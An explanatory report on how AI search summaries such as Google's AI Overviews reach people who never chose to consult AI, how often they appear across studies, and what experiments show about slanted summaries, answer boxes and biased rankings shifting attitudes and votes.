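# How AI search summaries and other unrequested AI text influence what people believe

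## How can AI influence someone who never chose to consult it?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar use of language models, and a person who opens one has chosen to consult an AI. A lot of AI-written text now reaches people who haven't made that choice. Google, for instance, places an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, at the top of many search results pages. Unchosen exposure means encountering AI-written text without having decided to consult an AI system, whether or not the reader notices.

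Suppose someone with a sore knee wants to know whether daily ibuprofen is safe. They could encounter an AI-written answer in at least four ways without asking for one.

Someone might type a question into Google, expecting links, and find an AI-written search summary above them. The searcher asked a question but didn't choose to put it to an AI. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, contrast chatbots, which people actively choose, with overviews, which Google puts into everyone's default search. They add that many readers may not realise that a machine wrote the overviews.

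A person might also write to an online pharmacy and get an automated reply. They chose to consult the pharmacy, not an AI, and the reply comes under the company's name. There may be no human to ask instead.

A third possibility is that someone reads an article about knee pain that a language model wrote but that isn't labelled as AI-written. Chatbot users know that an AI wrote the answer and can discount it accordingly, but this reader has no cue to do so.

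Finally, the person's sister might read one of these texts and mention over dinner that daily ibuprofen is fine. This stretches the definition a little, since the person hears the content without seeing the text. But it is the case furthest from opening a chatbot, because the person has not asked a machine anything, and a label on the original text would not have helped them.

The same person can choose to consult AI on one occasion and encounter it without choosing to on another. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening has still not chosen to see the AI summary above their search results the next morning. An unrequested summary can also lead someone to consult AI. On a phone, a reader who expands an AI Overview finds a box for follow-up questions, which leads into AI Mode, Google's conversational search. A reader who types a question there has chosen to consult an AI system,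 even though they did not choose to see the overview.

### How a search summary is made

When someone searches "is it safe to take ibuprofen every day", Google's software first determines whether to show a summary. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), overviews are meant to appear where they add something to ordinary results and the company has high confidence in the answer. Google tries to keep them off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may hold them back on breaking news. It also tries to limit them on "data voids", which are odd or rare searches for which the web holds little good material. Google does not publish the exact criteria, so outsiders have to infer them by running searches and counting the overviews. Xu and colleagues did this and found that 64.7% of queries phrased as questions returned an overview, against 9.5%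 of the rest. Someone who types the full ibuprofen question is therefore much more likely to get a summary than someone who types "ibuprofen daily".

The next step is retrieval. Without it, a language model writes from patterns it learned in training and can produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. The standard remedy is grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches relevant web pages and has the model base its answer on them. According to Google's guide for website owners, its ordinary search ranking systems pull these pages from the same index that supplies the links.

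The model also generates a set of related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might prompt searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The ibuprofen question might prompt searches for long-term side effects, kidney damage and the maximum daily dose. The answer may therefore draw on pages that the searcher's words would not have brought up. This probably helps explain why Xu and colleagues also found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

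Google then generates the overview using a customised version of Gemini, its family of language models, together with the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts. The overview is new prose that combines several pages, and none of their authors wrote or approved it. Google says it sets a higher bar for supporting sources on health and money queries, and many of those overviews include advice to consult an expert.

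The software attaches links to pages that are meant to support the text, so that readers can trace each claim to a source. Google keeps changing how visible these links are. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced one round of changes in May. Since June, a British rule, the *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), has required the company to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately.

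Finally, AI text can influence people through its placement. Google puts the overview above the ordinary results, though sometimes below its own advertisements, and cuts long overviews short behind a "Show more" button. If the warning about stomach bleeding comes in the fourth paragraph, a reader who does not press the button will not see it. Searchers also cannot switch the feature off in advance. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes only a filter to apply after each search.

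### From exposure to behaviour

Suppose the overview opens with the false claim that daily ibuprofen is harmless for anyone. Someone would still have to believe the claim, act on it, and take enough ibuprofen to damage their kidneys.

Exposure means only that the summary was on the screen. Attention means that the person read it, and trust means that they considered it a reliable source. Belief means that they now think daily ibuprofen is harmless (and, for the belief to matter much, still think so next month). Behaviour means that they take the pills. Each step can happen without the next. A person can read the sentence and distrust it, or believe it and never buy ibuprofen. The order isn't strict either. In one experiment described below, people changed their stated votes without significantly changing their opinions of the candidates.

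Researchers usually measure one of these links, and other people then cite the result as if it were about another. Google wrote in 2025 that more than a billion people "use" AI Overviews. Because the feature appears by default, that figure counts everyone exposed to it, including any who did not read it. Click counts are a closer measure of attention, but a searcher who opens no link may have found the answer in the summary or may have given up. A questionnaire completed right after reading measures only what people believe at that moment.

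Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey (2025) argue in *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* that a single ready-made answer in a confident tone makes readers less inclined to look further, and that the effort of working through a list of links used to protect people. This claim about trust and habit is plausible, but they do not measure it.

### Boxed answers before AI

Google put answers above its links well before it used language models to write them. In 2014 it introduced what it now calls featured snippets. The Benton Institute's *Google Has Picked an Answer for You* describes how Google promotes a single search result as the answer, in a box with larger type, and how its voice assistant sometimes reads the text aloud. A snippet comes from one page, whereas an AI Overview is newly written from several, but in both cases the searcher asked for results and got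 an answer.

Snippets could be badly wrong. In 2017 a search for "presidents in the klan" produced a box naming four US presidents, although no president has ever been a member of the Ku Klux Klan. Snippets also drew attention away from the links. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 112 million queries in which a snippet's presence cut clicks on the first result from 26.0% to 19.6%. Some users trusted a snippet enough to reverse their view on disputed questions that science can answer, according to earlier research described in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023).

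### The experiments on biased rankings

The best-known experiments on search and persuasion concern the order of the links. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published them in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), which Epstein later appended to his US Senate testimony, *America's Digital Shield* (2023).

Researchers built a mock search engine and loaded it with 30 real search results about the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott. Every participant had access to the same pages, but one group saw those favouring Gillard first, another saw those favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. The participants were Americans who knew almost nothing about either politician, which made them reliably undecided. They read short biographies, stated how they would vote, searched for up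 to 15 minutes, and stated their vote again.

The headline measure is "vote manipulation power", or VMP. Let x be the number of people in the biased groups who supported their own group's favoured candidate before searching, and x′ the number who did so afterwards. Then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

In a national online experiment with 2,100 people, Epstein and Robertson ranked search results to favour one candidate. In the groups that saw biased rankings, the number of people who supported the favoured candidate rose from 701 before the search to 961 afterward, an increase of 37.1%. To disguise the slant, Epstein and Robertson put one result for the rival candidate in third place, and 91.4% of the people in these groups showed no awareness of the slant. The 120 who did notice moved, if anything, further toward the favoured candidate.

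The researchers then ran an experiment during a real election, India's 2014 national vote. They randomly assigned 2,150 people who had not yet voted to search rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These participants knew the candidates well, and the vote manipulation power (VMP) dropped to 10.6%.

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig accepts that the effect exists but objects to VMP as a measure of it. VMP adds the gains from pushing some people toward Gillard to the gains from pushing others toward Abbott, but a real search engine could favour only one candidate at a time. It also divides by the number of people who already supported the favoured candidates, not by the number of participants. Zweig shows that with three candidates the result can exceed 100%. As a share of all participants, the shift in the Indian study was between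 2% and 4%, depending on the candidate. The study had no control group to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

Zweig's correction is smaller for the American sample, where it roughly halves the figure. The 260 extra supporters came from 1,400 people in the biased groups, or about 19 in every 100. The raw shift was 25 points toward Gillard and 13 toward Abbott, but the control group also drifted 6 points toward Gillard. After allowing for that drift, the ranking alone shifted support by 18 or 19 points in either direction, which is still a large effect for people choosing between two unfamiliar candidates.

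The most widely repeated figures are "20% or more" and "up to 80%". Zweig traces the 20% to India, where Epstein and Robertson removed the 56 people who had moved against the bias. Removing them was bound to raise the average, and the VMP rose from 10.6% to 19.8%. The 80% is for moderate Republicans in the American sample, though Zweig places it in India too. It comes from a search through many subgroups, and some subgroup will usually show an extreme value by chance. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from Epstein's group, still gives the 2015 result as a shift of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. The dispute is about the size of the effect. In support of the effect itself, *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* cites several partial or full replications.

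### The experiments on single answers

The 2022 experiments are closer to today's search summaries, because they tested one answer in place of a ranked list. In the first, Epstein and colleagues put a biased answer box above search results with the same bias. VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who saw the box clicked on fewer results, an average of 3.35 compared with 4.25.

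In the second experiment, the results below the box were balanced, so only the box could shift participants' preferences. The VMP was 38.6%. Participants also marked their preference on a scale from −5 to +5, and the average moved from 0.08 to 0.97. The effect size (d), which is the change in the average divided by the spread of individual scores, was 0.26. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Stated votes also moved, but ratings of the candidates' trustworthiness and likeability did not change significantly. Epstein and colleagues find that unsurprising, since the box contained almost no information about the candidates beyond which was better.

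The third experiment used a simulated voice assistant and a different pair of Australian politicians. The VMP was 43.8% (d = 0.42) after one spoken answer and 65.8% (d = 1.04) after six answers slanted the same way, and this time participants' opinions also changed.

With biased rankings, people who noticed the bias had moved further toward the favoured candidate than those who didn't. With the answer box alone, those who noticed had moved less (12.5% against 44.4%). Epstein and colleagues' explanation is that everyday searching trains people to trust whatever ranks first, because most searches are for simple facts and the top result is usually right. People have had less of that training with a lone answer. If this is right, letting people see that a boxed answer is slanted might help, but the evidence is weak because only 23 people noticed the bias in the box.

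Zweig's objection also applies to the 2022 paper, which uses the same measure. Epstein and colleagues partly concede the point when they convert a VMP of 39% into 19.5 of every 100 undecided voters. The study's materials were also far blunter than most search summaries. One box read "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", and the spoken answers swapped the politicians' names while leaving the policies unchanged. Xu and colleagues found that Google's overviews appear less often on politically sensitive topics.

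These experiments guaranteed exposure and nearly guaranteed attention, because the researchers had recruited people specifically to look up the candidates. A few minutes later, they asked participants how they would vote. Epstein (2016), in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, nevertheless cited experiments of this kind as suggesting that Google had already been deciding more than 25% of the world's national elections. Supporting that estimate would require knowing whether Google's rankings favored a candidate in those elections, how many undecided voters saw them, and whether the shift in voting preferences lasted until polling day.

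## How many people meet AI answers they did not ask for?

Outside experiments, only some searches return an AI summary. Published estimates of that share, called the activation rate, range from 13.7% to 67% for the United States alone, all from 2025 and early 2026. Most of the spread comes from differences in which searches each team counted.

These rates also don't measure the share of people who see AI answers. If one search in five shows an overview, everyone could be seeing one every day or two, or a fifth of people could be seeing them constantly and the rest never.

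### Ways of counting searches

One approach is to log what people do online. For *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US organisation, bought the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. They belonged to a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits from postal addresses, and they had agreed to install an app that logs the web pages they open. The app logged the address of each page but not what appeared on the screen, so the researchers had a commercial service rerun all 68,879 distinct Google searches in April. Of these, 12,593 (18%) returned an AI overview, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*.

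This method misses work computers and other devices that people hadn't registered, and anything they did in an app instead of a browser. Google may also have shown an overview in March and not in April, or the reverse.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, built a Chrome extension that recorded the results page as it loaded. Their 1,065 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and had visited at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days. The experiment was mainly about clicking, so the extension hid overviews from some participants, redirected others to AI Mode, and left the results page unchanged for the rest. Excluding the AI Mode group, 770 people made 70,132 desktop searches in January and February 2026. Google generated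 an overview for about 42% of these searches.

Other teams run audits, in which they submit searches themselves and record the results. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, drew 12,000 queries at random from nine collections of real searches, including general questions, Covid queries and Amazon shopping queries. They used a service that automates Google searches to submit the same queries for 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025. Because the queries stayed the same, any change between the two years came from Google and not from searchers. The share of US searches that returned an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%.

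Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, assembled a benchmark of 11,500 queries and ran it over two days in December 2025, simulating a phone in Newark, New Jersey. Their headline figure, that 51.5% of queries returned an AI overview, covers only the 5,000 queries taken from a log of real searches published in 2020, which they consider the most representative part of the benchmark. The rate for the full benchmark was 65.6%, partly because much of the rest consists of questions. To check whether automated searches resemble a person's, they also compared the automated service with a researcher's own laptop on 100 queries. The sources cited in the overviews overlapped as much as they did between two automated runs.

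Each day for 40 days in spring 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the trending searches that Google publishes for the US in 19 categories. They submitted these searches from servers in Virginia, using a browser with no history. Of the 55,393 queries, 13.7% returned an AI overview.

| Study | When | Searches counted (US) | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | March 2025 | Browser searches by a panel of adults | 18% |
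| Aral and colleagues | 2025 | Fixed sample from nine collections | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 5,000 queries from an older log | 51.5% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January–February 2026 | Searches by active desktop Chrome users | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending searches | 13.7% |

### Why the rates differ

Trending searches are an odd sample. More than half of the queries that Xu and colleagues ran were about sport, and 41% were exactly two words long, a length at which Google returned an overview only 3.4% of the time. Just 7.6% were questions. The overall rate is an average of the rate for questions and the rate for everything else, weighted by how common each was:

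0.076 × 64.7% + 0.924 × 9.5% ≈ 13.7%

If half of the queries had been questions, the overall rate would have been about 37%, with no change in how Google treats either kind of search.

The studies agree much more closely on questions, where their rates differ by 14 points, than on searches overall, where they differ by more than 50. In the Pew Research Center data, 60% of searches that began with a question word returned an overview, close to the 64.7% for trending questions a year later. Aral and colleagues found a rate of 74% for questions in 2025, averaged over the first seven countries to get overviews, including the US.

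Phrasing a search as a question makes an overview somewhat more likely. Grossman and colleagues had a language model strip 1,000 questions down to keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". The share of searches that produced an overview fell from 86.2% to 76.5%. That drop is small compared with the gap between 64.7% and 9.5% in the trending searches. Most of that gap probably comes from what people ask about, so someone who shortens the ibuprofen question to a few keywords may well still get an overview.

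Google also shows overviews less often for new topics. When Grossman and colleagues ran trending searches in December 2025, 8.1% returned an overview. The rate was 4.8% for searches that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% for older ones. There are exceptions, such as 2 April 2026, a day of heavy searching about the Artemis II Moon mission, when the rate in the audit by Xu and colleagues reached 32.1%.

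Estimates also depend on when a study was done. The best evidence is the 25-point rise that Aral and colleagues found in the US on identical queries. Rates for people's own searches also rose, from 18% in March 2025 to about 42% in early 2026. Some of that increase may come from differences between the samples, since Agarwal and Sen included only people who were active online and recorded only their desktop searches. When Google announced its results for the third quarter of 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said users were asking longer questions, Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. In the 2025 browsing data, 8% of one- and two-word searches returned an overview, against 53% of searches of ten words or more. If people write longer queries, they will probably meet more overviews even if Google changes nothing.

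The device makes little difference to whether an overview appears. When Grossman and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark on a simulated desktop computer, overviews appeared 67.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% on the simulated phone.

Agarwal and Sen attribute the gap between their 42% and the worldwide audit's 67% to the queries, since the audit used a curated set and their figure comes from searches people made in the course of their day. They are probably right. An audit is better for comparing countries or years, because researchers can hold the queries fixed, but the 42% is a better estimate of the chance that an American's next search will return an overview, at least on a desktop computer. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, put the UK share at about 30% of searches in 2025. With 3 billion Google searches a month in the UK, that would be roughly 900 million results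 pages with an overview each month.

### Topics

Shopping searches seldom return an AI overview. The rate was 13% worldwide in the 2025 audit by Aral and colleagues, 14.6% among the trending shopping searches of 2026, and 17.4% when Grossman and colleagues submitted product searches that people had typed into Amazon. General knowledge searches return one far more often, at a rate of 65% worldwide.

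The share of health searches that return an AI overview depends on which searches researchers pick. It was 26.6% for trending health searches and 58% for the worldwide sample. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy returned one. A parent with a practical question is therefore much more likely to get an AI answer than someone following a health story in the news.

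Studies disagree most about political searches. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 7.5% of trending political searches and suggest that Google is deliberately holding them back. Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for, and 93.8% of those searches returned an overview. Their debate questions, on topics such as immigration law, also often returned overviews. The two results are compatible if Google is cautious about political news but not about politics in general. In that case, a voter looking up a candidate would usually get an AI answer, and Google's caution would not keep overviews out of elections.

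Overviews became more common on every topic, but the increase was by far the largest for Covid. Aral and colleagues found that 1% of Covid queries returned an overview in 2024 and 66% in 2025. The next largest increase they describe was for shopping, where the share roughly tripled from 5%. Health queries in general had already returned overviews 51% of the time in 2024, so it looks as though Google had been blocking overviews on Covid specifically and then stopped.

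Their explanation is political. They write that the Biden White House pressed platforms to curb Covid misinformation, and that Donald Trump signed an executive order condemning that policy on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Exposure to AI answers about Covid then jumped "almost overnight".

This is a conjecture. Aral and colleagues have one measurement from 2024 and one from 2025, so they can't tell whether the rate rose suddenly in the week of the order or gradually over several months. They cite no statement from Google about its reasons. They also say the Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* largely upheld the president's right to set such policy, but the Court ruled only that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Google says it limits overviews on rapidly changing topics, and it may have stopped treating Covid as one by 2025, which would also fit the numbers.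 Neither explanation accounts for why only half of the Covid overviews came with references, compared with 92% of the others.

### Countries

Aral and colleagues found AI overviews in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 a year later. In the large majority of those countries, 55% to 70% of queries returned one. Some of the exceptions are hard to explain. The rate was 7.4% in Iceland, where almost everyone is online, and 8.3% in Somalia. Google showed no overviews in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba. By 2025, a query's country was a better predictor of an overview than its topic or whether it was a question.

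People in countries without Google's AI overviews may still get AI answers from another search engine, such as Baidu in China. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) tested both search engines with about 500 queries each in Chinese and English. Baidu returned an AI overview for 82.0% of the Chinese queries but only 4.0% of the English ones. Google returned one for 97.6% of the Chinese queries and 97.0% of the English ones, far above any overall rate in the table. The queries may have been unusually likely to trigger overviews, or Google may have expanded the feature since the earlier audits. The audit ran one set of queries once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

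### From searches to people

The browsing panel makes it possible to compare a rate per search with a rate per person. Its 900 members averaged about 77 distinct searches each in March 2025. Suppose that everyone made exactly 77, and that each search had an independent 18% chance of returning an overview. The chance that a given person would meet at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.18)^77 ≈ 0.9999998

On these assumptions, the average person would encounter about 14 overviews in the month, and the chance that any of the 900 people would encounter none is about 1 in 5,000. But Pew Research Center found that only 58% of the panel encountered one.

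A large part of the gap comes from people who made no Google searches that the app could log. Chapekis and colleagues, who are researchers at the same centre, report that every recorded visit to a Google results page came from 647 of the 900 members. The other 253 had no chance of meeting an overview in this data. If 58% of the panel is about 522 people, then roughly 81% of those who searched met one. (This is only approximate, because the centre weights its percentages to match the US population.)

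The assumptions also fail for the people who did search. Some searched much less than others, and someone who made only three searches would have had a 45% chance of seeing an overview. One person's searches are also not independent, because people have habits. Someone who makes ten searches of one or two words, each with an 8% chance of showing an overview, has a 57% chance of seeing at least one, while someone who asks ten questions, at 60% each, is practically certain to see one. A minority of people who search often and ask a lot of questions can therefore see a large share of the overviews, while others see none all month.

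At the opposite extreme, Agarwal and Sen recruited people because they were active online. These participants averaged 91 searches over two weeks or less. If 42% of those searches produced an overview, Google would have generated about 38 per person.

The 58% figure probably underestimates how many Americans encountered a search summary that month, because people who searched only on an office computer or in a phone app count as unexposed.

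### What people say they have seen

Surveys can cover every device and search engine because researchers ask people directly. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* describes a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. In it, 65% said they came across such summaries at least sometimes, including 45% who said often or extremely often. Another 17% said rarely or never, and 13% weren't sure how often.

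The 65% does not really confirm the 58%, because the two figures are close partly by luck. The survey behind the 65% came five months later, when overviews were probably more common, and it wasn't limited to Google. "Sometimes" also has no fixed meaning, since one person might use it for a summary a day and another for two a year.

A more basic limit is that people can report only the AI answers they notice and recognise. A searcher who mistakes the AI summary at the top of the page for ordinary Google text will sincerely answer "never". The 13% who were unsure could include many such people, or many who hardly search.

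People can also report seeing AI answers that they didn't see. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 54% of people said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the previous week. The figure was 70% in Argentina, 64% in the UK and 61% in the US. In France it was 29%, although Google had not launched overviews there. Some French respondents will have used other search engines that give AI answers. Others may have mistaken something else for AI, such as one of Google's older featured snippets.

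Groups are also hard to compare because some may recognize AI summaries less often than others. In the August 2025 survey, 62% of adults under 30 said they often saw summaries, against 23% of those aged 65 and over. Older people may search less or ask different things, but they may also be less likely to recognize that a summary is AI-written. In the browsing records, Pew Research Center found no major difference by age in who had visited a page that mentioned AI. This only hints at a difference in recognition, because such pages included far more than search summaries. If older people do see summaries more often than they report, surveys will understate exposure most among the people least likely to know that AI wrote the answer.

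Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 whether they ever read the AI summaries in search results. Sixty per cent said yes, 30% said no and 10% weren't sure. The share who said yes was 72% among adults under 30 and lowest among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. The 65% from the previous summer measured how many people saw summaries, including those who scrolled past them, so the 60% isn't a fall.

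These studies also allow a rough estimate of how many people encounter AI text without seeking it out. About half of the adults whom Gottfried and colleagues surveyed never use chatbots. Since 60% read AI summaries, at least one adult in ten reads them without ever using a chatbot, and the true share is probably well above that. The browsing records give a higher minimum. In March 2025, 58% of the panel encountered an overview, while 13% visited the website of a chatbot or other AI tool. At least 45% therefore encountered an overview without visiting such a site in a tracked browser, though some of them may have used a chatbot app. In Britain, where 53% of adults say they often see AI summaries, Ofcom reports that people mostly encounter these summaries without looking for them.

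### Google's own count

Google reported that its AI overviews had over 2 billion users worldwide by July 2025, up from more than a billion earlier that year. By May 2026 the total was more than 2.5 billion (Fortune, 2026). No outside study approaches that scale, but the total doesn't measure how often people see overviews, because someone who saw one counts the same as someone who sees ten a day.

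In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) gave no new total for overviews, but said that the conversational AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users and that Google had combined the two into one search experience. Any combined count would mix people who wanted to ask an AI a question with people who wanted a list of links.

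## Do search summaries change what people believe?

Experiments suggest that search summaries giving only one side of a question change some people's minds slightly, for at least a few minutes. There is much less evidence about ordinary summaries or about whether any change lasts.

### An experiment with one-sided summaries

The most direct test is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, who counted overviews. In April 2025, Xu, Dash and colleagues recruited 2,004 American adults through Prolific, matched to the national population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant looked at a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

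Of the 12 results on the page, four described benefits, four described harms, and four gave neutral information, such as an explanation of pasteurisation. The researchers based the results on sources that included US health agencies, and they shuffled the order. They also invented the web addresses so that nobody could judge a result by its site's reputation.

They then told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to condense the results into about 100 words, highlighting either the benefits or the harms. For raw milk, the benefit summary listed easier digestion of lactose and possible protection against asthma, while the harm summary listed E. coli, kidney failure and bird flu. About 800 people saw a benefit summary and about 800 saw a harm summary. Half of them saw it at the top of the page and half in the middle. The remaining 396 people saw no summary.

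The control group saw the same 12 results as everyone else, and GPT-4o wrote the summaries using only those results, so the summaries added no facts to the page. If the control group had seen a blank page, a change in attitudes could simply have meant that the other participants had learned something about milk. In this design, a summary could change attitudes only by repeating some of the facts and not others, and by placing them where people would see them.

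Xu, Dash and colleagues also argue that all five groups paid similar attention, because their reading times did not differ significantly. But the control group averaged 86 seconds on the page, while each summary group averaged between 95 and 103. If the four summary groups are combined, the gap is about 12 seconds, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. People with a summary probably did read for slightly longer, so the groups' attention was probably not equal. This hardly undermines the main result, since a real summary adds text to the page too.

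The experiment can't show whether it mattered that an AI wrote the summaries, because no group saw the same 100 words under a human byline or in a featured snippet. The 2022 answer-box experiment, which involved no language model, found an effect of about the same size (d = 0.26), although it compared people with their own earlier answers instead of with a control group. My guess is that these effects come mostly from the text being one-sided and prominent.

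### The size of the shift

After looking at the page, participants rated the subject (drinking raw milk, for example) on three six-point scales: bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. The researchers averaged these ratings into an attitude score. They also asked participants how likely they were to do the thing in question, such as drink raw milk, and whether they supported a related policy, such as restricting its sale. The table gives the difference between each summary group and the control group, in points on the six-point scale.

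| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (d = 0.25) | −0.40 (d = 0.27) |
| Intention | +0.15 (d = 0.09), within chance | −0.35 (d = 0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.06 (d = 0.04), within chance | −0.34 (d = 0.23) |

In the policy row, a lower score after a harm summary should mean less support for restricting raw milk, because the policy statements favoured restrictions. Xu, Dash and colleagues conclude the opposite. Their figures would fit that conclusion if they reversed the scale before analysing it.

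The control group's average attitude was 3.43, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. Benefit summaries moved the average slightly above the middle and harm summaries moved it slightly below. Individual scores had a spread of about 1.5 points, so the effect size for the benefit summaries was

d = 0.375 / 1.48 ≈ 0.25

If attitude scores follow a bell curve, a shift of d = 0.25 would put about 60% of people who read a benefit summary above the control group's midpoint, compared with 50% of the control group. That is about 10 more people in every 100 with an attitude more favourable than the midpoint. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read the benefit summary would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

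The gap between people who saw opposite summaries was about twice as large, at nearly 0.8 points. That gap would be a misleading measure of one summary's effect because, as Zweig noted about the ranking experiments, a given page can push its readers in only one direction.

Only the harm summaries reliably changed intentions and policy support. But when the researchers compared the two kinds of summary directly, chance could explain the difference on every outcome, so the results don't establish that warnings persuade better than reassurance. The researchers still count all three outcomes as confirming their hypothesis, because they mainly tested whether the two kinds of summary, taken together, made any difference, and a clear result from the harm summaries is enough to pass that test. They had preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, but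 they disclose that they adopted this test afterwards.

Whether a summary appeared mattered more than where it appeared on the page. A harm summary lowered the average attitude by about 0.5 points at the top of the page and about 0.25 in the middle. Benefit summaries shifted it by about 0.45 and 0.3 points respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. If these results carry over to real searches, Google could reduce a slanted overview's influence by moving it down the page, but the overview would still affect readers.

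### Who moved most

Benefit summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the subject and on people who trusted AI. Each extra point of trust on a six-point scale added about 0.25 points to the shift in attitude, and the effect was detectable only among people with trust scores above 3.4.

Harm summaries, by contrast, changed attitudes by amounts that did not differ significantly between informed and uninformed people, or between trusting and distrustful people. They did have a larger effect on intentions and policy support among trusting people.

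*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar result for familiarity but a different one for trust. In this preregistered experiment, participants got AI search answers slanted for or against ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting changed their attitudes less, as did people who trusted AI, while people who assumed that machines are generally objective changed theirs more.

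The timing of the questions may explain some of the conflict. Xu, Dash and colleagues asked about trust and familiarity after participants had seen the page. Being persuaded by a summary might have led some participants to report more trust in AI, which would make trust look like a cause of persuasion when it was partly a result. Until this is resolved, it would be unwise to assume that distrusting AI protects people from being persuaded by it.

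### From a slanted summary to an ordinary one

The researchers deliberately made every summary one-sided, so the experiment measures the effect of a slant, not the effect of adding a typical overview to a page. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) reports cases of slanted overviews on Google. But an overview that listed both the asthma studies and the E. coli might not change the average attitude.

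Participants also couldn't click on anything. A real searcher who doubts a summary can open a link, and someone who reads several pages may reach a different view. Xu, Dash and colleagues argue that the static page fairly imitates how people come across AI text while browsing, and they mention a follow-up experiment with clickable results, which was then under review. Real searchers also write their own queries, often in words that reflect what they already think, so two people with opposite views of fluoride may not get the same summary.

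People may also pay more or less attention to summaries in everyday searches than they did in the study. The participants earned a dollar for a task with a median length of four and a half minutes, and the researchers told them to look at the page. Between 72% and 78% of those who had a summary said they noticed and read it. Someone hurrying to find a dentist's phone number probably reads less carefully. But a person with a sore knee who wants to know about daily ibuprofen has a reason to care about the answer, while most of these participants had no such reason to care about raw milk.

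The session lasted only a few minutes, so the results don't show what participants thought a week later. Participants also only stated their intentions, and nobody checked whether any of them bought raw milk.

A field experiment on real searches could avoid several of these problems. Agarwal and Sen came close when they hid overviews from a random group of people, but according to the registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), their experiment was designed to measure engagement with search results and publishers' pages, not beliefs.

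### Detail and tone

Features of an answer other than its slant might also affect belief. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied how much detail an AI answer contained and how confident it sounded. Each of the 304 American participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. They placed a slider between 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) and 100%, read an AI answer, and then adjusted the slider. They could not leave it at exactly 50%, so they had to take a side.

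Low-detail answers contained one source and one fact, while high-detail answers contained at least two of each, plus statistics. Hedged answers used phrases such as "I'm not sure", emphatic answers used words like "undoubtedly", and plain answers used neither.

The main measure was belief shift. Let x be a participant's slider position before the answer, x′ the position afterwards, and a the side the AI took (+1 if it supported the claim, −1 if it opposed it). Then

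belief shift = a × (x′ − x)

Suppose someone gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, reads an AI answer that supports it, and moves to 60%. Their belief has shifted by 30 points, and they have gone from doubting the claim to believing it. Someone who moves from 60% to 90% shifts by the same amount but already believed the claim, so a study that recorded only final verdicts would miss that shift.

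Plain answers produced the largest average shift, 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for emphatic answers and 10.6 for hedged ones. Plain answers also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic answers did not. Extra detail increased both shifts and switches. Wu and colleagues found that their language model wrote in the plain tone unless they told it otherwise.

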